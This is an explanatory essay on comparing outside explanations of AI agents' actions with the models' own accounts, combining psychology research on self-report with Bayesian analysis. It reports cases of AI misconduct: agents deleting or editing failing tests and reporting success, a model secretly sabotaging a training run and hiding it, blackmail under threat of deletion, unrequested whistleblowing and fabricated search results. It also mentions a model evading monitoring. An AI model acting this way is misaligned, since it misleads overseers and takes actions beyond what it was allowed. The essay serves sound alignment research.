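# Checking outside explanations of an AI model's behaviour against the model's own account

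## The outside explanation, the record and the model's own account

When an AI system does something nobody asked for, the people who test or run it usually want to know why. They read the stored text of the episode, compare it with similar episodes and settle on an explanation. This is an outside explanation, meaning one that comes from a person, another AI model or a tool that inspects the system's internals.

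Systems built on language models can also answer questions, so the evaluator can show the model what it did and ask it to comment. The answer is a self-report, meaning any statement a model makes about itself, its behaviour or its internal processes. A self-report that explains one particular past act is the model's own account of that act. This account may agree or conflict with the outside explanation. Either way, it is not obvious what the evaluator should conclude, since a model can accept a wrong explanation or reject a right one.

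Researchers who study people have long used versions of this check. In stimulated recall, they play someone a recording of an episode and ask what that person was thinking at the time. In a member check, they show their interpretation to the people it describes and ask whether it is right.

### A coding agent deletes a test

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation, one short piece at a time. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anything outside the window can affect the next words only through its effect on the parameters during training.

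An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file or run a command. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model then writes its next request. Many models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. In practice, the record can be incomplete. Some companies release only a summary of the chain of thought. For a coding agent, the messages alone may not be enough, so *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating such incidents, asks developers to also keep snapshots of the file system.

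In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding agent to make an online shop's program pass its tests, short pieces of code that run the program on a known input and check the output. Eleven of the twelve tests pass. The one that fails checks a discount for returning customers, and in a comment above it, someone wrote two years ago that the pricing rules would change soon. The agent tries two repairs that don't work. It mentions the failing test and the old comment in its chain of thought, then deletes the test and reports that all tests pass.

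Two evaluators read the transcript. One concludes that the agent deleted the test to get a passing score (explanation A), and the other that the agent thought the test was obsolete (explanation B). The transcript is consistent with both explanations.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) measures real behaviour of this kind by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the specification, for example by changing a function's expected output from 4 to 5. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification, and told the agents not to modify the test file. In the preregistered part of the study, two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes. Three other models cheated in 264 of 360, mostly by making the program fit the bad test. In 27 of those 264 episodes, the agent edited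 the test file. One of the three models, Qwen3.7-Plus, reported its edit with the words "Also fixed a bug in test_solution.py."

That description has some basis, since the test did contradict the specification and so in a sense had a bug. But the agent also had a plain instruction to leave the file alone. The evaluator can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model treated the edit as a repair or merely presented it as one, and so again faces something very like A and B.

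### Four things that "why" can ask for

A and B compete only because they answer the same question. "Why did it delete the test?" can mean at least four different things, and answering one may leave the others unanswered.

The evaluator may want to know the trigger, meaning the feature of the prompt that set off the act, which might be the old comment or the wording of the request. If the comment was the trigger, deletions should become rarer without it. Evaluators can check this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature and run the model again many times. Hopman and colleagues, cited in the warning-shot post, studied models that blackmail people when faced with deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs when its prompt included an instruction to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to pursue its goals, and in 18% without that instruction. This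 is good evidence about the trigger, but it doesn't show what the model was after, if anything.

An engineer may want to know what the model computes internally. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) separates descriptions of a model's behaviour, such as how its outputs shift when someone changes the input, from mechanistic descriptions, which concern its features (internal patterns that stand for something), circuits (groups of components that work together) or parameters. A mechanistic answer has to match what happens inside the network, and neither A nor B, as stated, describes that.

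A and B attribute a belief or an aim to the agent, but there is no settled view of what such an attribution would have to match. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) observes that no definition of intention is universally accepted and that ascribing intent to artificial agents is contentious. The paper offers two definitions, one based on the agent's representation of the world and one based on its behaviour. It proves them equivalent for agents that are robustly optimal, which roughly means that they keep choosing the best action as circumstances change. A coding agent that deletes the test on some runs and repairs the program on others is not obviously robustly optimal.

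The warning-shot post more modestly treats motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. On that view, A is correct if "it acts to secure a passing score" also predicts what the agent does elsewhere, for example when the documentation marks the failing test as current. The post acknowledges that one circuit in a model might drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it, in which case there may be no single coherent motive.

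Finally, a developer may ask which training produced the tendency. A correct answer has to match the model's history, and in particular how the model would have turned out with different training. The transcript of the deleted test doesn't record that history.

A real case shows how several of these answers can be true at once. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory material about the company. According to the warning-shot post, a closer look showed that the model read the planted text as a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions in through outside material, and that the behaviour came from training to ignore such attacks. So the trigger was the planted text, the attributed belief was that an attack was under way, and the origin was adversarial training. An evaluator who wanted one of these answers and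 got another could easily record a disagreement where there was none. Similarly, if the agent in the invented case replies that it deleted the test because of the comment above it, that reply fits A as well as B, because an agent intent on a passing score could have used the comment as a pretext.

### What the evaluator asks the model

An evaluator can ask the model what happened, why it happened, or whether a proposed explanation is right, and each kind of answer needs a different check.

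Evaluators can compare the model's answer about what happened with the record and the state of the files. They should include the files because a closing message can be accurate but misleading. For example, "all tests pass" is true after the deletion, but only of the eleven tests that remain.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives a clear example of the difference between checking what a model did and checking why it did it. In one simulated workplace, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run, secretly arranged for it to load a file of zeros instead of the approved data, and then reported a routine success. When the fictional project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved package, the model admitted that it had not, and the files confirm this. It later explained that it had put its own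 assessment of the experiment above her directives and had hidden its actions to avoid detection. Files can't confirm that explanation, but the model's earlier chain of thought supports it. There, the model ruled out cancelling the run openly because the team would simply restart it, and concluded that "The key, then, is to intervene subtly."

Suppose the project lead had instead written, "You hid this because you disagreed with me. Is that right?" She would then have supplied the explanation herself, and the model would only have had to agree, which it could have done even if it had nothing of its own to report.

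Questions also differ in whether they are about one act or a tendency. "Why did you delete this test?" is about a single run, while "Do you delete tests when you cannot fix the program?" is about how often the model does so, and a correct answer has to match many runs. Agents behave differently from run to run, so answering one question does not answer the other. In 20 runs of the scenario with the training job, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11, interfered openly in 8 and did not interfere in 1. Its confession in one covert run could be accurate and still not describe what it did in 9 of the other 19.

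Self-reports about tendencies can also be badly wrong. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 written dilemmas about whether to take an improper shortcut at work, and it never chose the shortcut. As an agent in the coding tasks, it cheated in 103 of 120 episodes. The two parts of the study used different tasks, and Ozer and Nti warn that the overall comparison includes few models, but the gap for this model is too large to be noise.

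### Faithful and plausible explanations

Both A and B sound reasonable to a reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness, a separate property, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process.

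Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge relies on it. An evaluator who reads "the test was obsolete" faces much the same risk. Language models have trained on a vast amount of human explanation, so they can produce a plausible reason for almost any act, whatever its actual cause. The evaluator's own explanation can also be plausible but wrong, since Explanation A may appeal to someone who has seen many agents cheat even if this one did not.

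Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, found a case in which each of a model's stated reasons was plausible but the reasons were unhelpful when taken together. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It endorsed many motives at once in its justifications, including ethics, the law and the protection of investors. When Aditya and Gerson removed the ethically charged content, the rate fell to 35%, a drop roughly three times as large as any other single change produced. Yet ethics was not the motive the model cited most often, so its list could give the wrong idea of what mattered most even if every motive on it was true.

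Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use proxies to judge whether an explanation is faithful, that these proxies rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper on how to investigate suspicious acts by models, acknowledges having no ground truth about why a model acts and takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. The model's own account would be one more piece of evidence to set beside those experiments, and could not by itself settle whether an explanation is correct.

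### An ordinary mistake or knowing misconduct

Lynch and colleagues want to know whether a model that acted against its operator made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict and went ahead anyway, because the two call for different safeguards. The warning-shot post makes the same distinction. It classes a bad action as misalignment if the system knew that the action violated the user's intent and proceeded, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Its example is a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs a stronger and more expensive safeguard.

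Explanation B matches the mistake reasonably well, but explanation A does not match the misconduct, because an agent could delete a test purely to secure a passing score and never register that the programmer, who did ask for passing tests, would object. The warning-shot post describes such a case with Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to commit a small change to a code library but could not do so until it had fixed a large number of existing errors. In 13% of runs it found a workaround that violated its instructions. The rate fell as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggests that the model was avoiding the work. But it never steered reviewers away from what it had done, and the researchers found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove. They add that they could easily be wrong, since the model may have suspected it was being tested or misunderstood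 the choice of reviews.

It is unclear what counts as understanding the conflict. In Ozer and Nti's study, counting two models that they added later, the agents recognised the clash between test and specification in their reasoning in 454 of 467 cheating episodes, but explained it clearly in the final report in only 142. When one extra sentence told the agents that the specification took priority and that they should leave the bad test failing and report it, they did not cheat in any of 280 further episodes. Many of the agents that cheated may therefore have noticed a contradiction in their orders without settling which order the user cared about more. The evidence of knowing misconduct is stronger for the 161 episodes in which the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misaligned agents, accordingly gives separate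 scores for whether a model's reasoning shows that it understood the scenario and its consequences, and for whether it offered a justification.

To decide between mistake and misconduct, Lynch and colleagues look at what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning (which they treat with caution) and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs. They do not include questioning the model afterwards, although they quote what Gemini said when the project lead pressed it. They also report another run of the same scenario that gives a reason to treat such statements with care. After the lead caught its tampering, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether to confess, truthfully, to being a misaligned agent, because the investigation that followed might stop the experiment it opposed.

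## How researchers ask people to comment on records of what they did

Psychologists, sociologists and psychoanalysts have long asked people to comment on their own behaviour, and have argued for decades about what the answers are worth.

### Replaying the episode

Suppose a human programmer had deleted the discount test while a screen recorder was running. In stimulated recall, a researcher plays her the recording soon afterwards, ideally the same day. The researcher stops it at chosen points, such as the second failed repair and the moment before the deletion, and each time asks what she was thinking at that moment. The researcher doesn't propose a reason or ask her to justify what she did.

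Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist, introduced the method in 1953 to find out what students were thinking during lectures and discussions. An observer could see who was speaking but not who was following the argument. Bloom taped the classes, played parts of the tapes to the students within about two days and asked them to recall their thoughts. He believed that a person given enough of the original cues again could relive the situation.

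Bloom also tested how well students remembered what people had said and done in class, which he could check against the tape. Their recall was about 95% accurate within two days, but only about 65% accurate after two weeks. He couldn't check their memory of what they had been thinking, so he had to assume that memory for thoughts holds up about as well as memory for events.

Mario von Cranach and colleagues in Bern developed a closely related method, the self-confrontation interview, which they described in *Goal-Directed Action* (1982). They filmed people doing something with a purpose, showed them the film straight afterwards in short stretches, and asked what they had thought and felt during each. They also had trained observers code the visible behaviour, and asked untrained observers what they took the person to be doing. They used the interview as evidence about conscious thought, and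 relied on the observers for what the person did and what it meant to other people.

### What people can put into words

A person who watches such a film may not be remembering anything. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report only what they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory, or what they attended to earlier and can retrieve from long-term memory. Short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at a time, and new items push out old ones.

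Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report that she reached 315 along the way, because she had to hold that number in mind. When she adds 3 and 4, she retrieves 7 from memory and has no steps to report. With practice, people start to retrieve answers they once had to work out, so a beginner can sometimes describe steps that an expert can't.

Delay makes reports less reliable because much of what passes through short-term memory never reaches long-term memory. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing one new item takes 8 to 10 seconds of processing. Even stored items can be hard to find later, or easy to confuse with similar ones, especially after many similar trials. People then fill the gaps by inference and may not know they are doing so.

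"Why" questions cause a different problem, which asking sooner doesn't fix. In many activities people don't attend to their reasons, so they may have no memory of them. The programmer asked "Why did you delete it?" may have to work out an answer on the spot. Her answer could be correct, but it would be a hypothesis about herself. Ericsson and Simon have similar doubts about asking people to summarise how they generally do a task, since people may describe how it ought to be done. They also doubt questions about what someone would have done in other circumstances, because people can't remember events that didn't happen.

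The form of the question also affects the quality of the evidence. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone solved a problem by first aiming at an intermediate goal, X. The experimenter can ask "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and get a yes, ask which subgoals the person used and hear "X", or ask for everything the person remembers and hear X mentioned unprompted. The three answers appear to contain the same information, but Ericsson and Simon consider the unprompted mention the best evidence and the bare yes the worst, because a person can say yes without remembering anything. By this standard, "You hid this because you disagreed with me. Is that right?" is a very poor question.

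They recommend having people think aloud during the task, or asking them immediately afterwards what they remember about that one episode. The researcher should then compare the report with other evidence, such as an analysis of the ways someone could have solved the problem. An omission is only weak evidence that a step didn't happen, since people can forget a step or fail to notice it for many reasons.

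Reports collected in this way can be very accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people put a card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. In another sorting experiment, by Schwartz, the reasons people gave fitted what they had done on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. However, these people were deliberately following rules they could state, so the results are weaker evidence about choices made from habit or on impulse.

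Stimulated recall fits this advice only in part. Researchers ask open questions about particular moments, but the recording also supplies a lot of context. Seeing the old comment on the screen may remind the programmer that she read it, or it may equally lead her to conclude that she must have read it.

### Shoppers and stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had already argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often explain their behaviour without consulting any memory of what caused it. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

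Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for reasons. When asked directly whether it had played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to influence choices by changing how the garments smelled, and had not planned to study position.

They also found the opposite error. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

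Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who are asked what caused their response judge what would plausibly produce such a response. They draw on theories they share with those around them, such as the theory that people choose stockings for their knit or weave. Their answers are often right because the theories are often right, but an outsider who holds the same theories should then be right just as often.

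Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a job applicant's file. They varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was physically attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted the effects from short descriptions of the facts.

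For ratings of intelligence, the correlation with the true effects was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' reports had a correlation of −0.31, and the outsiders' predictions were about equally inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation.

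### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. The shoppers may have been right that something other than position mattered more to their choice, or may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking foolish. The studies also don't show that people could never report such causes, for example if an experimenter trained them and interrupted them mid-decision. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they said their own predictions about what would matter were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

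Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies asked for information that people could not have had in memory. Many compared groups who saw different things. A person in one group can't remember why she behaved differently from people in another, since she never made that comparison. The stocking experiment has a similar problem, because the preference for the right-hand side shows up only across many shoppers. They added that many studies asked too late, and that some questions contained enough background for people to answer without trying to remember.

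*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection is properly about the process. For example, a shopper may correctly report that she compared the last two pairs and thought the last one felt smoother, without knowing that its position influenced how it felt.

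Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and had put their claim in a form that no evidence could refute. They also criticised the statistics, and when they reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. The original correlations are fragile because each compares reported and true effects for only five facts, so a real but moderate correlation could easily come out near zero.

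The stocking result still matters to anyone who wants to know what triggered an act, because people can be unaware of a trigger that only a comparison of many cases reveals, and can confidently deny it. The result casts much less doubt on reports about aims. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people usually know more than observers about their own plans, feelings and focus of attention. So the programmer's word is weak evidence that the old comment didn't influence her. But if she says she meant to restore the test later, she may well know something the recording doesn't show, although she could also be lying.

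### Explaining a choice that nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made, whereas the shoppers had explained their actual choices. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this work as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's, which they describe as widely cited but lacking a follow-up research programme.

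A researcher sat across a table from each participant and showed them photographs of two women. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, an independent group had judged the two women equally attractive. The participant pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the researcher handed them that photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, however, the researcher used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

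The 120 participants each judged 15 pairs of photographs, and the researcher switched the photographs in three of them. Participants noticed about 13% of the switches at the time, and the figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who later said they had suspected something. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some gave reasons that applied only to the photograph they were holding, such as earrings that the woman they had chosen was not wearing.

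The explanations for switched faces did not differ from the others in emotion, detail or confidence, according to the British Psychological Society's account of the experiment. Johansson told the society that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants had not been afraid to say that something was odd. The interviews are some evidence of this, but participants who were too polite to object during the experiment might also have been too polite to do so when interviewed.

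Members of the same group found similar results when they let people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly swapped the samples. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

This experiment is the closest to what an evaluator does with a transcript, because the participants were in effect commenting on a false record. Researchers have since tried versions of it on language models. The original experiment shows that a person can give a detailed and confident explanation of an act without remembering it. But the choices were minor, and often between options that people liked about equally. People may be much better at noticing a false record of something that mattered to them.

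### Asking whether an interpretation is right

In a member check, participants judge the researcher's conclusions. The researcher may send them a transcript or a summary of the findings, or discuss the findings with a group of them. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba made the best-known case for the practice in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), calling it the most crucial technique for establishing that a study is credible.

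They argue in part that a researcher who observes people from outside can misread what those people meant to do, and that the people themselves are well placed to correct the error. A participant who reads the interpretation may also add new information. If the researcher tells the programmer that she seems to have deleted the test to get a passing score, she might reply that her manager had told her that morning that the shop was dropping the discount. The member check has then produced information that the researcher can confirm with the manager, which is much more useful than the programmer's opinion of the interpretation.

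Michael Bloor, a sociologist, tried the method in the 1970s on surgeons who decided which children should have their tonsils or adenoids removed. He sent each surgeon a description of how that surgeon seemed to reach decisions and asked whether it was accurate. Bloor came to doubt that such answers could validate an analysis. The surgeons were busy and had little interest in sociology, and their replies depended on how closely they had read the description and on politeness. He concluded that researchers should treat the replies as more data to interpret.

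Janice Morse and colleagues raised a different objection in 2002. A researcher who studies many people usually combines their cases into something more abstract, so individual participants may not recognise themselves in the result. Giving way whenever a participant disagrees may make the study worse, because it keeps the analysis too close to what each individual already believes. This objection is strongest for explanations of general tendencies. A programmer can say whether a description of what she did one afternoon is right, but she has no special authority on why programmers in general delete tests.

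People may also tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear. This problem is worse when they depend on the researcher, and psychoanalysts have argued about it for a century.

### A patient's "yes"

In psychoanalysis, the interpretation is often about something the patient doesn't remember. Sigmund Freud discussed such interpretations in "Constructions in Analysis" (1937). He used "construction" to mean an account of some forgotten part of the patient's early life. The analyst pieces it together from dreams, associations and behaviour, then presents it to the patient.

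Freud begins with a critic's complaint that analysts take an interpretation as confirmed whether or not the patient agrees with it. If the patient rejects it, the analyst calls the rejection resistance and counts that as confirmation too.

Freud replies that analysts shouldn't accept either answer at face value. A "yes" may mean that the patient recognises the construction as correct, but it may also mean nothing, or even be a convenient way to keep the analyst from discovering something else. A "no" often means only that the construction is incomplete. Freud therefore looks for indirect confirmation. He gives a "yes" weight only if the patient then produces new memories that complete and extend the construction. If a construction is wrong, he expects the patient to be unaffected by it.

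This is more careful than the critic acknowledges, and it resembles Ericsson and Simon's preference for details that people volunteer. However, it works only if the new memories don't come from the analyst. Freud thought this danger was greatly exaggerated and claimed he had never led a patient astray in this way.

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, disputed this in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). He argued that patients want to please the analyst and soon learn which remarks interest the analyst. The same influence that leads a patient to say "yes" can therefore produce a dream, association or apparent memory that fits the interpretation. If so, these indirect confirmations are not independent of the interpretation, and collecting more of them doesn't strengthen the case for it.

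Grünbaum thought Freud had once given a serious answer to this objection. In his 1917 lectures, Freud argued that an interpretation resolves a patient's conflicts only if it matches something real in the patient, so successful treatment shows that the interpretation was correct. But Grünbaum pointed out that people also recover without treatment, or after therapies based on quite different theories, so a cure can't show that the analyst was right.

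He also rejected Jürgen Habermas's view that the patient is the final judge of an interpretation, citing Nisbett and Wilson against it. A patient who explains what caused her symptoms may be applying a theory of what generally causes such symptoms, and after some years of analysis she may well have learned that theory from her analyst.

The patient's agreement is therefore weak evidence for the interpretations, though they may still be true. The evidence would be stronger if a patient recalled something the analyst had not expected and a relative or an old letter then confirmed it.

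### Memory, a stake and a vocabulary

Stimulated recall and the self-confrontation interview both assume that the person remembers the episode independently of the recording. If she doesn't, she is watching it much as any other viewer would, and her comments are one more outside explanation. A member check depends less on remembering the episode, because someone who has forgotten a particular afternoon may still be able to correct a researcher's misunderstanding of her job.

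But a member check assumes that the person cares whether the interpretation is right. Bloor's surgeons had little at stake, and some could approve a description without reading it closely. A strong stake can also be a problem, since it gives a person reason to object to an unflattering description even when it is true. If the programmer could lose her job over explanation A, she will probably prefer B. The psychoanalytic patient wants to recover and to have the analyst's approval, and both wishes make it easier to agree.

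All of these methods also depend on people being able to describe what they did in their own words. Ericsson and Simon warn that a fixed set of answers may not match how people thought about the task. If none fits, people will pick one anyway, and the researcher can't tell from the answer that it was a poor fit.

Nisbett and Wilson give an example of a person's own terms making his report more accurate. An 18-year-old says a loud band made a party more enjoyable, while a 40-year-old, asked how he would react to such a party, expects the noise to spoil it. The 18-year-old is probably right about himself because he has his own theory of what makes a party good. A patient who has learned to describe her childhood in her analyst's terms loses this advantage, and her agreement with the analyst may mainly show that she has learned those terms.

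## What agreement between the two explanations is worth

Suppose the evaluator who favours explanation A asks the coding agent about the deleted test, and the agent replies that it wanted a passing score. She will probably feel more confident in A. The argument behind that confidence has three premises:

1. The agent's account depends on what actually caused the deletion.
2. The agent formed its account independently of explanation A.
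3. The account and explanation A mean the same thing.

If all three hold, the match would be an odd coincidence unless A were true. Two witnesses are better than one for the same reason, provided both saw the event and they haven't talked to each other.

### The premises and the deleted test

The agent's account depends on what caused the deletion only if the agent would have answered differently had the cause been different. Two runs could have identical transcripts even though the prospect of a passing score caused the deletion in one and the old comment caused it in the other. If the agent gives the same answer after both runs, it will be right about one of them, but its answer can't help anyone tell them apart.

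Nothing guarantees that a model does better than this. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) explains that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation that starts from the answer it has already given. That computation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may build a plausible story from the answer alone.

Eftekharizadeh gave four small language models multiple-choice questions that began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three of the models, this sentence raised the share of answers naming X by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen X, three of the four mentioned the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

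A model could still use the expert's opinion to produce its explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh also looked for signs of this inside the models. In the most promising case, editing an internal pattern linked to the planted sentence had a large effect, but editing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it, so most of the effect had little to do with what the sentence said. The fourth model passed one such test, though there were other possible reasons for the result. The experiments don't show whether the explanations drew on the real cause.

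The two explanations are most clearly not independent when the evaluator tells the agent what she thinks. They may not be independent even if she says nothing, because she and the agent may both have learned that coding agents often cheat, and both may give that explanation. Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders matched people's reports about themselves for much the same reason, since both groups shared the same theories.

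Independent explanations can still be strongly correlated, since two correct explanations will match. They are independent if, given the actual cause, knowing the evaluator's explanation doesn't help predict the agent's answer. The training method in *Self-CTRL* (2026) removes one source of dependence by having the model describe how it handles a type of request without seeing what it did with a particular one, and handle that request without seeing the description. An evaluator can do something similar by writing down her explanation before she questions the agent and keeping it out of her questions.

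The two explanations may also use the same words but mean different things. The philosopher Sandis describes someone who smells bread and goes into a shop to buy a loaf. The smell moved him to go in, but it wasn't his own reason for buying bread. Similarly, "because of the comment" could mean that the comment triggered the deletion, or that the agent took the comment as its reason.

"The test was obsolete" is ambiguous in another way, because the agent may be defending the deletion without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates reasons that justify an action to an impartial observer from reasons that guided the person who acted. If the agent is only defending the deletion, an evaluator who holds explanation B has a justification she might accept, but not a second account of what caused the deletion.

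### How far an answer should move the evaluator

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in confidence that an answer should produce. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

odds of A after the answer = odds of A before × (probability of the answer if A is true ÷ probability of the answer if A is false)

The odds of A are the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If the agent is equally likely to give the same answer whether A is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the evaluator has learned nothing about A, however confident the agent sounds.

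Suppose an evaluator has read the transcript and thinks A and B are equally likely. For simplicity, assume exactly one of them is right. She asks the agent, "Did you delete the test to get a passing score?" The agent tends to agree with people, so it says yes with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.8 if A is false. A yes therefore multiplies the odds of A by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. This raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or about 0.53. The yes is weak evidence because the agent would say it almost as often if A were false.

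Now suppose she asks only, "Why did you delete the test?" The agent names the passing score with probability 0.5 if that was the cause and 0.1 if it wasn't. If it names the passing score, the ratio is 5 and the probability of A rises to 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

| What the agent does | Probability if A is true | Probability if A is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
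| Says yes to A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.53 |
| Says no to A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Names A unprompted | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Doesn't name A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to how often the agent names the passing score when A is false. If that probability is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the agent's answer raises the probability of A only to about 0.63. A rate that high wouldn't be surprising, since language models were probably trained on a good deal of text about coding agents that cheat, and could offer A as a guess about such agents in general. Evaluators can estimate how readily a model accepts false explanations by offering it some they know to be false.

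### When the agent disagrees

In the first invented case, a no lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.33, while a yes raises it only to 0.53. A denial deserves attention here because the model agrees with nearly everything. Before she asks, the evaluator should expect a yes with probability 0.85. Her possible conclusions, weighted by how likely she is to reach them, must average to the 0.5 she started with, so the likely answer can move her only a little and the unlikely one moves her much more.

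That changes if the model tends to deny misconduct. Suppose it denies A with probability 0.7 when A is true and 0.8 when A is false. A denial then lowers the probability of A only from 0.5 to about 0.47, and an admission raises it to 0.6.

People often give an admission extra weight because the speaker loses something by making it. A language model's admission probably doesn't deserve that extra weight, because models can be very quick to take the blame. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify an answer written by a teenager and then explained their mistakes. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions.

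With the open question, if the agent doesn't name A, the probability of A falls to 0.36. But not all of those replies are evidence against A. Suppose that, if A is true, the agent names the old comment with probability 0.3 and gives a vague reply with probability 0.2. If A is false, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. Naming the comment then lowers the probability of A to 0.3, but a vague reply leaves it at 0.5, because the agent is equally likely to be vague whether or not A is true. An evaluator who counts every reply other than A as disagreement will wrongly count the vague ones against A.

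A model's silence about a trigger can be worth even less. Eftekharizadeh's models hardly ever mentioned the expert, although the expert's supposed opinion had changed a large share of their answers. If the coding agent is like them, it would probably leave out the old comment whether or not it had triggered the deletion. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the omission can't count against the view that the comment was the trigger.

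### Two readers of one transcript

The evaluator in these examples had read the transcript before she gave A a probability of 0.5, so the likelihoods she multiplies by have to describe how the agent would answer given that transcript.

The shared-record problem arises when the agent's account depends only on the transcript. Given the transcript, the agent is then equally likely to name the passing score whether A or B is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The account adds nothing for an evaluator who has already drawn everything relevant from the transcript.

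Double counting is easy to overlook because the agent's answer looks like new evidence. Suppose the agent wrote "only one test left" just before the deletion. The evaluator takes this line as a sign of A and raises the probability of A to 0.7. The agent then rereads the same line and says that it wanted a full set of passes. If the evaluator raises the probability to 0.8 because of this answer, she has counted the same line twice.

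A good track record doesn't solve the problem either. An agent might name the right cause in most episodes because most transcripts make the cause obvious, yet do no better than chance in an unclear episode such as this one. The evaluator would want to know how often the agent is right in unclear episodes, but those are also the ones where it is hardest to find out which explanation was right.

No real evaluator notices everything in a transcript, so an agent's own account can point her to evidence she missed. A coding agent's transcript may contain hundreds of commands, and she may have read only the last few closely. Suppose the agent says it compared the failing test with a new price list much earlier in the run, and she finds that it did. She should now take B more seriously because of the comparison in the transcript, which would be just as good a reason if a colleague or another model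 had pointed it out.

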